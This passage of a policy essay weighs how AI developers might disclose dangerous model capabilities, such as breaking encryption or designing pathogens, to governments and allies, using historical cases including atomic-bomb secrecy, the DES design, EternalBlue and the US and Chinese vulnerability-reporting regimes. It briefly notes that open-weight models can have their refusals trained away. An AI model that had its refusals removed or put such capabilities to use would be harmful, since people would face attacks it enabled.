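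American companies already report to foreign governments when they sell products abroad. The EU requires detailed reports on the most capable models sold there, and nobody treats Anthropic or OpenAI as disloyal for sending them. Britain has less power to require disclosure. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed statutory powers for model access and mandatory incident reporting among the things British law lacks. The British institute therefore depends on the goodwill of American labs and, to some extent, of the American government.

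Telling Britain would do little to keep a secret from the NSA, because the two countries' intelligence agencies work closely together. But it would make the secret harder to suppress. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that in December the prime minister's office said Britain agreed with the NSA's assessment of the encryption risk. The British government has its own banks and hospitals to protect, so it has reasons to act even if the US government would rather wait.

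### Leaks and loyalty

Every extra recipient adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose each has a 5% chance of leaking a report and a 30% chance of failing to act on it, independently of the others.

| Recipients | Chance of a leak | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 4 | 19% | 1% |

If a leak and a failure to act are equally bad, the best number of recipients is three, because a fourth raises the risk of a leak by more than it lowers the risk of inaction. The numbers in this example are invented, but it gives developers some reason to choose a few recipients carefully rather than tell everyone they can think of. The recipients also have to be independent. Three agencies that answer to the same president may all stay silent if the president orders them to, and telling all three would then have increased the risk of a leak without making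 action more likely.

A developer can reduce the damage from leaks by telling recipients different things at different times. On the first day, the pathogen lab could tell the clearinghouse and a health agency what its model can do and show them the evidence. A few days later, it could brief a congressional committee's senior members from both parties. It could brief an allied institute and rival labs once work on a vaccine had begun. The designs would stay at the lab, where a few cleared scientists could read them, so a leak from the committee might start a panic but would not reveal how to make the virus.

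Delaying the reports to other bodies brings back the danger that the first recipient will bury the matter. Software security uses deadlines to reduce this danger. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes software flaws 45 days after they are reported, even if the vendor has no patch, which gives vendors a reason to hurry. A lab can hardly threaten to publish a pathogen, but it could tell the health agency on the first day that it will brief Congress on a fixed date.

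Leaving out the method protects less when the secret is an attack on encryption, because knowing that the attack exists is itself a clue to finding it. The developer should tell very few bodies about such an attack, at least until replacement algorithms are in wide use.

Restrictions on use are meant to stop recipients from misusing what they are told. Congress included some in the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, which lets federal agencies use what companies share for cybersecurity and a few other purposes, such as preventing deaths or prosecuting certain crimes. The permitted purposes do not include attacking foreign networks. Agencies also generally cannot use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, which should reassure firms that fear punishment for reporting.

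But Congress wrote the law for cyberattacks and software flaws, so it would not cover the pathogen report. It was also due to expire in December (Constantin 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). Without a statute, a developer can ask for a contract but may never learn if a secret agency breaks it. A committee that knows the terms has a better chance of discovering a breach.

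The objection from loyalty is mainly about foreign governments. Voters elect a president and Congress to conduct foreign policy, and a company that briefs other countries on its own takes over part of that job. The objection is serious when it applies to giving a foreign state the means to attack. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, secretly gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design because he feared an American monopoly. Bohr also wanted to keep any one state from holding the secret alone, but Hall made the decision for everyone and gave the method to a dictator.

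Bohr took his case to Churchill and Roosevelt, and when they refused, he did not secretly go to the Soviets. A developer need not be as deferential about warning a friendly democracy, as long as the warning is lawful and contains nothing an attacker could use. It can report to its own government at the same time and list all the other recipients in the report. Officials could then object before the developer shared anything more, and each recipient would know who else might ask what it had done in response.

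## Does withholding buy time?

Scientific secrets rarely last, so a developer that keeps quiet about a dangerous capability can usually hope only for delay. In that time, defenders might prepare, or a dangerous government might lose power. But if other people are about to make the same discovery anyway, silence achieves very little and leaves everyone without a warning.

Between 1934 and 1946, physicists tried to keep the physics of the atomic bomb from Germany, in the most famous attempt to buy time by withholding a discovery. They hid results from the public and foreign colleagues while trying hard to get their own governments to listen. Their experience is therefore much better evidence about hiding a discovery from rivals than about hiding it from one's own state.

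### Szilard's secret patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron hit an atomic nucleus and released two more neutrons, those two could release four, and so on, producing an enormous amount of energy. He applied for a patent the next year. Weart explains in *Scientists with a secret* that a patent was then the only way a scientist could restrict what others did with his work.

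Patents are normally public, so Szilard needed a government to keep his secret. The War Office saw no reason to keep it secret. In 1936 he assigned the patent to the Admiralty, which ran the navy, after warning of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. He also proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only privately. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy and suspected he wanted the patent for the money. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind.

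By December 21, 1938, Szilard agreed with them and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. He did not know that two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had just split uranium. When he found out in January, he hurriedly cancelled his letter. The patent had been secret for nearly three years, but that had not held Germany back, because German chemists made the crucial discovery themselves and published it.

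### Joliot's refusal

Szilard was by then in New York, where he tried to persuade Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if people may die of it.

On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group. He warned that splitting uranium might release neutrons, that this might lead to bombs, and that physicists might have to stop publishing. He promised to send a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, describing his own experiments but not mentioning secrecy, so the French had good reason to think that he would publish first. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group reported in *Nature*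 that fission does release neutrons.

Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing at Columbia. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on March 16, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. They then asked the journal to delay publication. Fermi still opposed secrecy but accepted the majority's wish. At the end of the month Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

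Joliot refused. According to Weart, he disliked secrecy on principle and could hardly believe that everyone would keep to such a pact. He also feared that if others published first, his group would lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. An inaccurate American news release had led the French to think that scientists in Washington had already announced the result. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's official account, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* sent in before all the Americans had joined the plan.

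On April 22, *Nature* published the French group's estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons, enough to make a chain reaction look feasible. (The true figure is about 2.5.) The article led one British physicist to warn his government, and scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart thinks Szilard had come "within an inch of success".

Joliot's cooperation in withholding results could have hidden some important numbers, perhaps for a few months. But Soviet physicists in Leningrad were also measuring the neutrons from fission in the spring of 1939, and German physicists could have done so too. The idea of the weapon was already public. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found that in 1939 it was "common knowledge" that an atomic bomb had come closer, although most physicists expected the next generation to build it.

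### Hiding from Berlin, appealing to Washington

The physicists approached the American government in the same month they tried to stop publication. In March 1939 George Pegram, who ran Columbia's physics department, arranged for Fermi to brief the navy, which asked only to be kept informed. Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that August, and Roosevelt appointed a committee on uranium. At its first meeting, in October, an army officer argued that morale, not weapons, wins wars. The committee still promised some money for graphite, which Szilard wanted to use in a reactor, and the army and navy provided $6,000 in February 1940.

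Szilard had lost patience by then. That month he completed a paper arguing that a reactor made of uranium and carbon would probably work, sent it to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor to hold it. He used the unpublished paper to press Washington for action. Einstein wrote that it would appear in print unless someone stopped it, and an adviser passed this on to Roosevelt. The committee met again in April, and its chairman asked Szilard to delay publication, which he did. But the committee made no firm recommendation about the research. An admiral at the meeting suggested that if the physicists wanted censorship, they should organize it themselves.

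Within weeks, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to the editors of scientific journals on behalf of a National Research Council committee, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group discussed each paper by post, approved the harmless ones and circulated the others to a small number of researchers. The withheld papers would be published later, with the original date and a note acknowledging the writers' public spirit, so that the writers would not lose credit, as the French had feared. Szilard had suggested paying young physicists extra, since they needed publications to make a name.

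The scheme was voluntary, and Smyth calls it "very successful in preventing publication". German armies were overrunning France at the time, which helped. Ernest Lawrence, who headed the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

The committee started slightly too late to stop one important paper. In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, had worked out that a reactor should turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that might itself undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him not to publish. But on June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of this process without seeing its connection to fission. British scientists protested. When another Berkeley group identified plutonium, it sent papers to the journal in January and March 1941, but these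 did not appear until April 1946, as APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) recounts. Their main secret had been known for months by then, because the United States had destroyed Nagasaki with a plutonium bomb and Smyth had publicly described the element.

### Why German physicists rejected graphite

The most valuable thing the Americans withheld was probably a measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down, because slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. This form makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, so the reactor works only if the moderator absorbs very few neutrons.

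Graphite is a good moderator if extremely pure. The worst common impurity is boron. A boron atom is roughly 200,000 times as likely as a carbon atom to absorb a slow neutron, so five boron atoms for every million carbon atoms double the absorption. Szilard had trained as an engineer and discussed impurities with the manufacturer of Columbia's graphite, which went on to develop a purer kind.

In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but Pegram sided with Szilard and Fermi gave in.

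In Germany, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen reported in January 1941 that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be useful. Their sample probably contained boron. The Germans relied instead on heavy water, and they never had enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. He adds that Soviet physicists had also neglected carbon, and that the French physicists who escaped to England led the British to do the same. So withholding the figure kept useful information from America's future allies as well as from Germany.

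Later research suggests the silence mattered less than once thought. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, drew attention to boron within months of Bothe's report. The historian Mark Walker has argued that army officials then understood that purer graphite might work but thought it would cost too much, especially since they expected heavy water from occupied Norway. If he is right, the American figure would have given them a better reason to pay for purer graphite, rather than correcting a simple mistake. The silence may well have delayed a German reactor, but low priority also slowed the project, so it is hard to show that the silence delayed a German bomb.

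Turner's idea stayed secret for a much shorter time. In July 1940, about two months after Turner wrote his paper, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested to the German army that a reactor could produce a new explosive element. Physicists in Britain had also thought of plutonium by the end of the year, though the letter from Berkeley may have helped some of them. Between June 1939 and February 1940, according to Weart, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union each worked out that a reactor was possible with a suitable moderator. None of them published this, but their secrecy kept it from almost no one who mattered. A good physicist could reach these conclusions by reasoning from published results. The carbon figure was harder to replace because it required a difficult measurement on unusually pure material, and the Germans already believed they had the answer.

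### The missing papers

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed the American silence in early 1942. He had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and a note about this had appeared in the *Physical Review* in 1940. While serving in the air force near Voronezh, he went to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response and almost nothing else on fission. The well-known nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on it. Flerov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

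Breit's committee had hidden the results, but the absence of articles revealed that it was hiding something. How much this mattered is uncertain. Soviet spies in London had already sent Moscow a British committee's finding that a uranium bomb was feasible, which was far more informative than missing articles. It is also unclear whether Stalin ever read Flerov's letter. The Soviet government ordered a small project that September, and the missing articles were at most an additional reason for doing so.

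AI companies came under similar suspicion in the autumn of 2026. After OpenAI released a list of 376 mathematical papers, Birch (2026) remarked in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* on October 22 that cryptography was "conspicuous by its absence". He also relayed a report that labs were discreetly checking whether their models could break important encryption. Six weeks later, the NSA confirmed that AI companies had made cryptographic discoveries. But outsiders can be wrong in such cases. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early talk came from misreading the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that labs were withholding "bombshells".

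A rival that notices a gap in a lab's publications can infer where to look, but not what method to use. That clue can still be useful, particularly to someone searching for an attack on encryption. To avoid giving it, a lab would have to keep publishing ordinary work on the subject, or stop before anyone expected it to publish.

### How long discoveries stayed secret before AI

Some mathematical secrets have lasted for years. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised what is now called RSA encryption in 1973, four years before researchers at MIT did. In 1974 the IBM team designing the Data Encryption Standard knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened their cipher against it and, after talking to the NSA, told nobody else. Academics rediscovered and published the attack only around 1990. IBM, a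 private company, thus hid a dangerous method from the public and foreign governments for about sixteen years, but shared it with its own government.

Software flaws can also stay secret for a long time. In 2017, researchers at the RAND Corporation studied about 200 tools for exploiting unknown flaws and estimated that outsiders discover roughly 6% of the flaws in such a collection in a year. A Harvard study that year used much larger public records and put the rate of rediscovery at 15% to 20%. The two studies counted different kinds of flaw, but both imply that outsiders did not discover most secret flaws within the first year.

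These figures come from a time when few people were qualified to look for weaknesses, and they worked slowly. Several AI labs now train similar models and ask them similar questions. Suppose a rival lab has an 8% chance each month of finding a given weakness, and so takes about a year on average. With one such rival, the secret has a 61% chance of lasting six months. With four such rivals working independently, the chance falls to 14%.

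The numbers are invented, but the leading labs really are close in capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first on an index of general ability, with Google's best model near the top. Anthropic and OpenAI also found their encryption weaknesses separately, though outsiders can't tell whether the second discovery came days or months after the first.

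### How far behind the open models are

A capability becomes much harder to contain once an open-weight model has it, since anyone can download the model and train away its refusals. Several studies estimate how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, makes a similar comparison for hacking, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is in the middle of the range.

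| What the estimate compares | Open-weight models | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall, from China | 93 days |
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon's Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3, from China | 6 to 7 months |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 (Mozilla) | Open models in general | About 4.4 months |

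A lab can keep a capability to itself for longer than these figures suggest, because Raschka counts from a closed model's public release, and labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a lab first uses a model internally for about six weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, Barry's estimate implies that about eight months pass between the lab's first use of a new hacking ability and the release of a model with that ability that anyone can download.

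A rival whose model has a similar overall score also may not make the same discovery. It has to ask the model the right question and may need a lot of computing power, which does not come with a downloaded model. But a Chinese company may have an unreleased model that is better than any it has published.

These delays are short compared with the time some defences take. If the labs found the encryption weaknesses in the summer of 2026, a downloadable model might be able to find them by some time in 2027. The two labs expect to finish replacing their own encryption around then, but the deadline for federal agencies is years later. Withholding the method could protect the first companies to act, but not everyone who would still be using the old encryption. The labs and the government therefore needed to start the replacement early, even if this revealed that something was wrong.

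### Theft

A secret can be stolen on its first day, even if the thief's own scientists are far behind. Breit's committee kept papers out of the journals, but it could not stop spies at Los Alamos from passing on the American bomb design, which the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed.

VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work on encryption, and he notes that the labs are responsible for their own security. The labs say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened protection of their most capable models. The findings may be easier to steal, because a written proof of an attack may fit on a few pages that an employee could memorize or photograph. A model's weights are much larger and harder to copy unnoticed, but a thief who got them could also use them to look for other attacks.

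The risk of theft is a reason to keep fewer copies, including copies held by the government. It is also a reason to tell the government something, because counterintelligence officers can watch for foreign spies in ways a company cannot. The lab with the pathogen could ask for help guarding its designs without handing them over.

### Slowing the research itself

A lab that stops looking for dangerous results has less to hide or protect from theft. The Trump administration reportedly asked the labs for such a pause in their work on cryptography. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argues against the idea in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports careful disclosure and closer coordination between labs, security agencies and cryptographers, especially when defenders need time, but she distinguishes caution about publishing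 a discovery from slowing discovery down. She writes that nobody can assume mathematical results will stay inside one country or a few AI labs, so slowing legitimate research does not prevent adversaries from finding the same things.

Her second argument is that trying to break encryption makes it stronger. Birch recounts an example from July 2026, in which Mythos Preview, working largely alone for about 60 hours, found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages that had survived two years of expert review. For the smallest test version, the work needed to recover a secret key fell from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a 67-million-fold reduction. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US government's selection process. If Anthropic had avoided such research, the flaw might have come to light only after banks and governments had started to depend on HAWK. Goldwasser co-founded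 a company that sells encryption products, but this commercial interest does not affect the example.

The argument shows only that a pause cannot prevent a discovery forever; a pause might still delay one. If the leading American labs are several months ahead and their rivals learn from their publications and released models, a pause could slow the rivals too. It could also reduce the amount worth stealing. But a pause also uses up the lead. If the labs stop for three months and a Chinese competitor 93 days behind keeps working, the competitor could catch up while American defenders learn nothing new about which systems are weak. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point when they wrote in their joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

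Goldwasser's argument is stronger for encryption than for the pathogen. Cryptographers can replace a method once they know it is weak, so finding the weakness first is an advantage. Knowing one more way to make a virus spread helps a vaccine team much less, so a lab has better reason to stop in that case.

### Rivals and one's own government

Hiding a method from rivals can delay them. It works best when the rivals have made a mistake, as the Germans did with graphite, or have little reason to look. In AI, the delay seems likely to last months, and fewer when several labs are close to the same result. The delay is valuable if somebody uses it to build defences. IBM had protected its cipher against an attack method before academics discovered the method, and the NSA could start replacing encryption while the labs kept their methods secret.

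The physicists told their government about fission, but it was slow to act. Smyth puts total spending on the American uranium projects at about $300,000 by November 1941, nearly three years after the discovery of fission. None of the physicists tested whether a scientist could gain time by hiding fission from his own government. If Szilard and Fermi had told Washington nothing, American work would have started later, but officials would still have heard about the bomb from Britain, which shared its conclusions in 1941.

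A developer today has even less control over when its government finds out. Its secret lasts only until another lab reports the same capability, an ally passes on a warning, an employee talks, or the NSA finds it with its own model.

Officials who do not know about a danger also cannot use the delay to prepare for it. A developer that fears misuse has to hope that the political or legal situation changes before the government gets the capability another way. The developer might be able to withhold it until an election six weeks away, or until a court that is due to rule soon decides whether a surveillance programme is legal. It is very unlikely to be able to withhold it from a president with three years left in office, because the president's staff may be able to download a model with the same capability within about eight months.

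## What states have done with dangerous knowledge they were given

A developer can rarely keep a capability from its own government for long, so a great deal depends on what governments do with dangerous knowledge. Past cases are the obvious evidence, but few are known because governments hide both their best and worst conduct in this area.

### Advice from the makers of the atomic bomb

By 1945 the American government had the physicists' ideas, the factories to turn them into bombs, and most of the people who understood the weapon. Some of those people only then tried to influence how officials would use it.

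In June seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Leo Szilard, wrote a report for the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that international control would require. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson, so he left it with a covering note from their superior, Arthur Compton, who objected that the report ignored the lives a quick end to the war might save.

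Stimson's advisers had already recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. They asked four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, about alternatives. The four replied on June 16 that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and the advisers kept to their recommendation. Officials therefore considered the Franck Report's main proposal, a demonstration, and rejected it partly on the advice of other scientists.

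Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard dated the petition July 17 and sent it through official channels. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until August 1. It then went to Stimson's office, and Truman almost certainly did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima on August 6.

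It might have made no difference if he had. His advisers were nearly united, while the scientists were divided. In a poll of 150 of them at Chicago that July, 46% chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by a chance to surrender. This was the most popular option, and officials could take it as support for bombing a city. But the democratic argument for telling the government everything assumes that elected leaders will decide knowing the relevant facts and objections. Here, a general who wanted to use the bomb controlled whether the president heard the objections. The scientists could not insist, because they had already given the government everything it needed from them.

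A formal restriction on use worked little better. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States each promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945 with little debate. The agreement was secret, and senior members of Congress were appalled when they learned of it in 1947. Britain gave up its right of consent in January 1948. A later Congress or president may feel no obligation to honour a secret promise, so a developer negotiating limits on how an agency may use its discovery should want the legislature to know about them.

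The scientists had more success after the war, when they could argue in public. They campaigned against a bill that would have given the military a large role in running atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge.

### A stronger cipher with a shorter key

IBM's engineers knew by 1974 how to carry out differential cryptanalysis, an attack that academics rediscovered around 1990. They were designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and the NSA was advising them.

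DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. In each one it combines part of the message with part of the key and passes the result through eight small tables, called S-boxes. An attacker who follows a single message cannot tell what enters a table, because the unknown key has altered it. With two messages, the key cancels out. Write *a* and *b* for the matching bits of the two messages, *k* for the key bits, and ⊕ for an operation that gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they agree. Then

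(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

Even without the key, the attacker therefore knows how the two inputs to the table differ. Some input differences tend to produce particular output differences. The attacker can work out the key by following these tendencies through the rounds for enough pairs of messages.

In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994), who had been on the IBM team, explained how the team defended against this attack. They chose tables in which any input difference led to the same output difference in at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs, a chance of one in four. They also arranged the connections between rounds so that an attacker would have to predict the output of about 20 tables in a row. If the tables behave independently, such a prediction succeeds at most once in about a trillion attempts. When academics tried the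 attack on DES, they needed the target to encrypt roughly 160 trillion messages of their choosing, so the attack was useless in practice.

IBM kept the design rules secret after discussions with the NSA. According to Coppersmith, publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened the American advantage over other countries in cryptography. Presumably the NSA was using the attack against foreign ciphers, or hoped to. It may well have known of the attack before IBM did. The secrecy left users of other ciphers, including civilians, exposed to the attack. FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, was one of the first systems academics attacked with the rediscovered method.

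The NSA's advice on key length was less helpful to the public. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) concluded that the agency had not tampered with the design but had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency wanted 48 bits instead of 64, and the two sides settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 1/256 as many possibilities to try as a 64-bit one. Most participants in a 1976 workshop thought someone could build a machine for $10 million to $12 million that would take six months to ten years to try every key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in less than three days.

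The government thus helped protect American banks against an attack that few people knew about, but left DES weak against one that only a rich organisation could afford at the time. The secrecy also led many outsiders to suspect a "trap door" in the tables. They were wrong about DES, but similar suspicions about a later standard were probably right. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption needs, and NIST then withdrew the standard.

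### Five years of EternalBlue

EternalBlue was a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. Former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA used it for more than five years and gathered an extraordinary amount of intelligence with it. The NSA found the flaw itself, so the episode shows how an agency holds dangerous knowledge but not how it treats a developer's report.

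Microsoft's customers were vulnerable throughout that time to anyone else who found the flaw. The two 2017 studies of rediscovery put the chance of someone else finding a flaw at between 6% and 20% a year, which implies 27% to 67% over five years.

Attackers got EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool, through a leak and did not have to rediscover the flaw it exploited. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. When the agency learned that EternalBlue was among the stolen tools, it warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on March 14, 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later. On May 12 attackers, whom the US government later identified as North Korean, used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry reached at least 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital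 trusts. In June Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in another attack, NotPetya, which a former White House official estimated did about $10 billion in damage.

The NSA's warning protected everyone who installed the patch, but the agency warned Microsoft only because it had lost control of the tool. Goodin notes in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that officials failed to tell the public how severe the flaw was. Two months after the patch was released, many organisations had not installed it. According to Fortune (2017), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accused the government of "stockpiling" flaws it could not protect and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles.

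The NSA did not intend for anyone to attack hospitals with its tool, and a lab that gave its pathogen designs to a trusted security agency would likewise risk their use in attacks that neither intended.

### How the United States decides whether to keep a flaw

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. ("Equities" are the competing interests of different agencies.) The process dates from 2010, and the White House published the current charter in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. An agency that learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known is supposed to submit it to a review board, which includes the NSA, the CIA and the Defense Department as well as civilian departments such as Treasury, Commerce and Energy. The members vote if they cannot agree, and an agency that objects can appeal to the National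 Security Council. If the government keeps the flaw, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason to use the flaw. It tells the board to weigh four kinds of interest:

- **Defence.** How many people use the product, how likely adversaries are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it, and whether the maker can fix it and users will install the fix.
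- **Intelligence, policing and military operations.** How useful the flaw is against important targets, and whether the agency has another way to reach them.
- **Business.** How companies would react if they learned that officials had known about the flaw.
- **Foreign relations.** How disclosure, or the discovery that the government had kept the flaw, would affect other countries.

These questions are sensible, and EternalBlue would have done badly on most of the defensive ones. But the charter attaches no numbers to them, and outsiders never see the board's answers.

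The latest public figures appear to be in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which covers fiscal year 2023. The government disclosed 39 flaws that year. It had submitted 29 of them for the first time, and it disclosed the other 10 after reconsidering flaws that had entered the process in earlier years. The board sometimes changes its mind, then, but users of the affected products had to wait. The appendix omits the number of flaws the government kept. It also states that nobody knows how many of the 39 the makers fixed, because the intelligence agencies do not collect this information.

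Congress's intelligence committees receive a fuller, classified report. It includes how many flaws agencies submitted and how many they excluded from review, so the committees can at least work out what share the government discloses. According to the law's text on Lexaris, the director can skip a year's report by notifying the committees.

Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out that loopholes let the government withhold some flaws from the review, including those that officials hold under a non-disclosure agreement with a company or a foreign partner. A developer that insists on confidentiality when it reports a flaw could therefore make it easier for an agency to keep the flaw secret without consulting anyone. The developer should make sure the agreement always allows the government to tell the product's maker about the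 flaw.

It is unclear how well the process would handle flaws that AI models find. The charter sends flaws in NSA-approved cryptography to the NSA, which is supposed to submit them to the board. The charter's questions about patches make little sense for a weakness in the mathematics of encryption. The board disclosed 39 flaws in one year, and it would struggle if a single model found thousands.

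The NSA does disclose valuable flaws even when no theft forces it to. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about an error in how Windows checked elliptic-curve certificates, which would have let attackers disguise malicious software as genuine. It also let Microsoft publicly credit the agency as the source.

### China's 48-hour rule

A Chinese regulation that took effect on September 1, 2021 requires businesses to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. The official aim is defensive, and *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) describes duties meant to get flaws patched promptly and help users take precautions. The rule also bars researchers from publishing a flaw before a patch is available, unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry. Software companies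 elsewhere often ask researchers for similar restraint.

The danger is that an intelligence officer can learn of a flaw from these reports while the maker is still working on a patch. In *Sleight of hand*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced the reports through China's bureaucracy. The ministry has to share what it receives with the police ministry and the national emergency response centre for computer networks. That centre runs a database whose partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a company that has worked for the military and has links to the hacking of an American health insurer.

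The Chinese government has punished a company for reporting a software flaw to it too late. In late 2021, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free software component that millions of programs used. Alibaba told the foundation that maintained Log4j and could fix the flaw, but did not promptly tell China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months.

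Evidence suggests that the security services exploit the flaws they receive. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the Ministry of State Security had delayed listing serious flaws in a public database it runs so that hackers could use them first. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a patch, and called the new rule a likely reason. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) concluded that the ministry exploits vulnerabilities that people submit to the government.

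Later counts are harder to interpret. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* attributes twelve zero-days to China in 2023, five in 2024 and ten in 2025 up to the time of writing. The company's analysts suspect that China is saving its best flaws for a crisis, noting that Chinese organisations are publishing fewer flaws and that hacking competitions have become more secretive. But the counts cannot settle whether China uses the reports or hoards them if a rise in attacks is taken as evidence of use and a fall as evidence of hoarding. Google's researchers still found China-linked groups to be the most prolific state users of zero-days in 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

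The public evidence shows that companies' compulsory reports reach people whose job is to attack, and that those people had delayed publishing flaws for their own benefit before the rule existed. It does not trace any particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. A Chinese developer whose model finds a flaw in foreign software should still expect the security services to consider using it. Separately, 151 security companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year directly to the Ministry of State Security, and Cary and Del Rosso consider it "almost certain" that these are evaluated for such use.

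Both countries let their intelligence agencies keep software flaws secret. The main differences are that American law does not force companies to give the government the flaws, and that departments with an interest in patching vote on those that agencies submit for review.

### Mythos and the export-control directive

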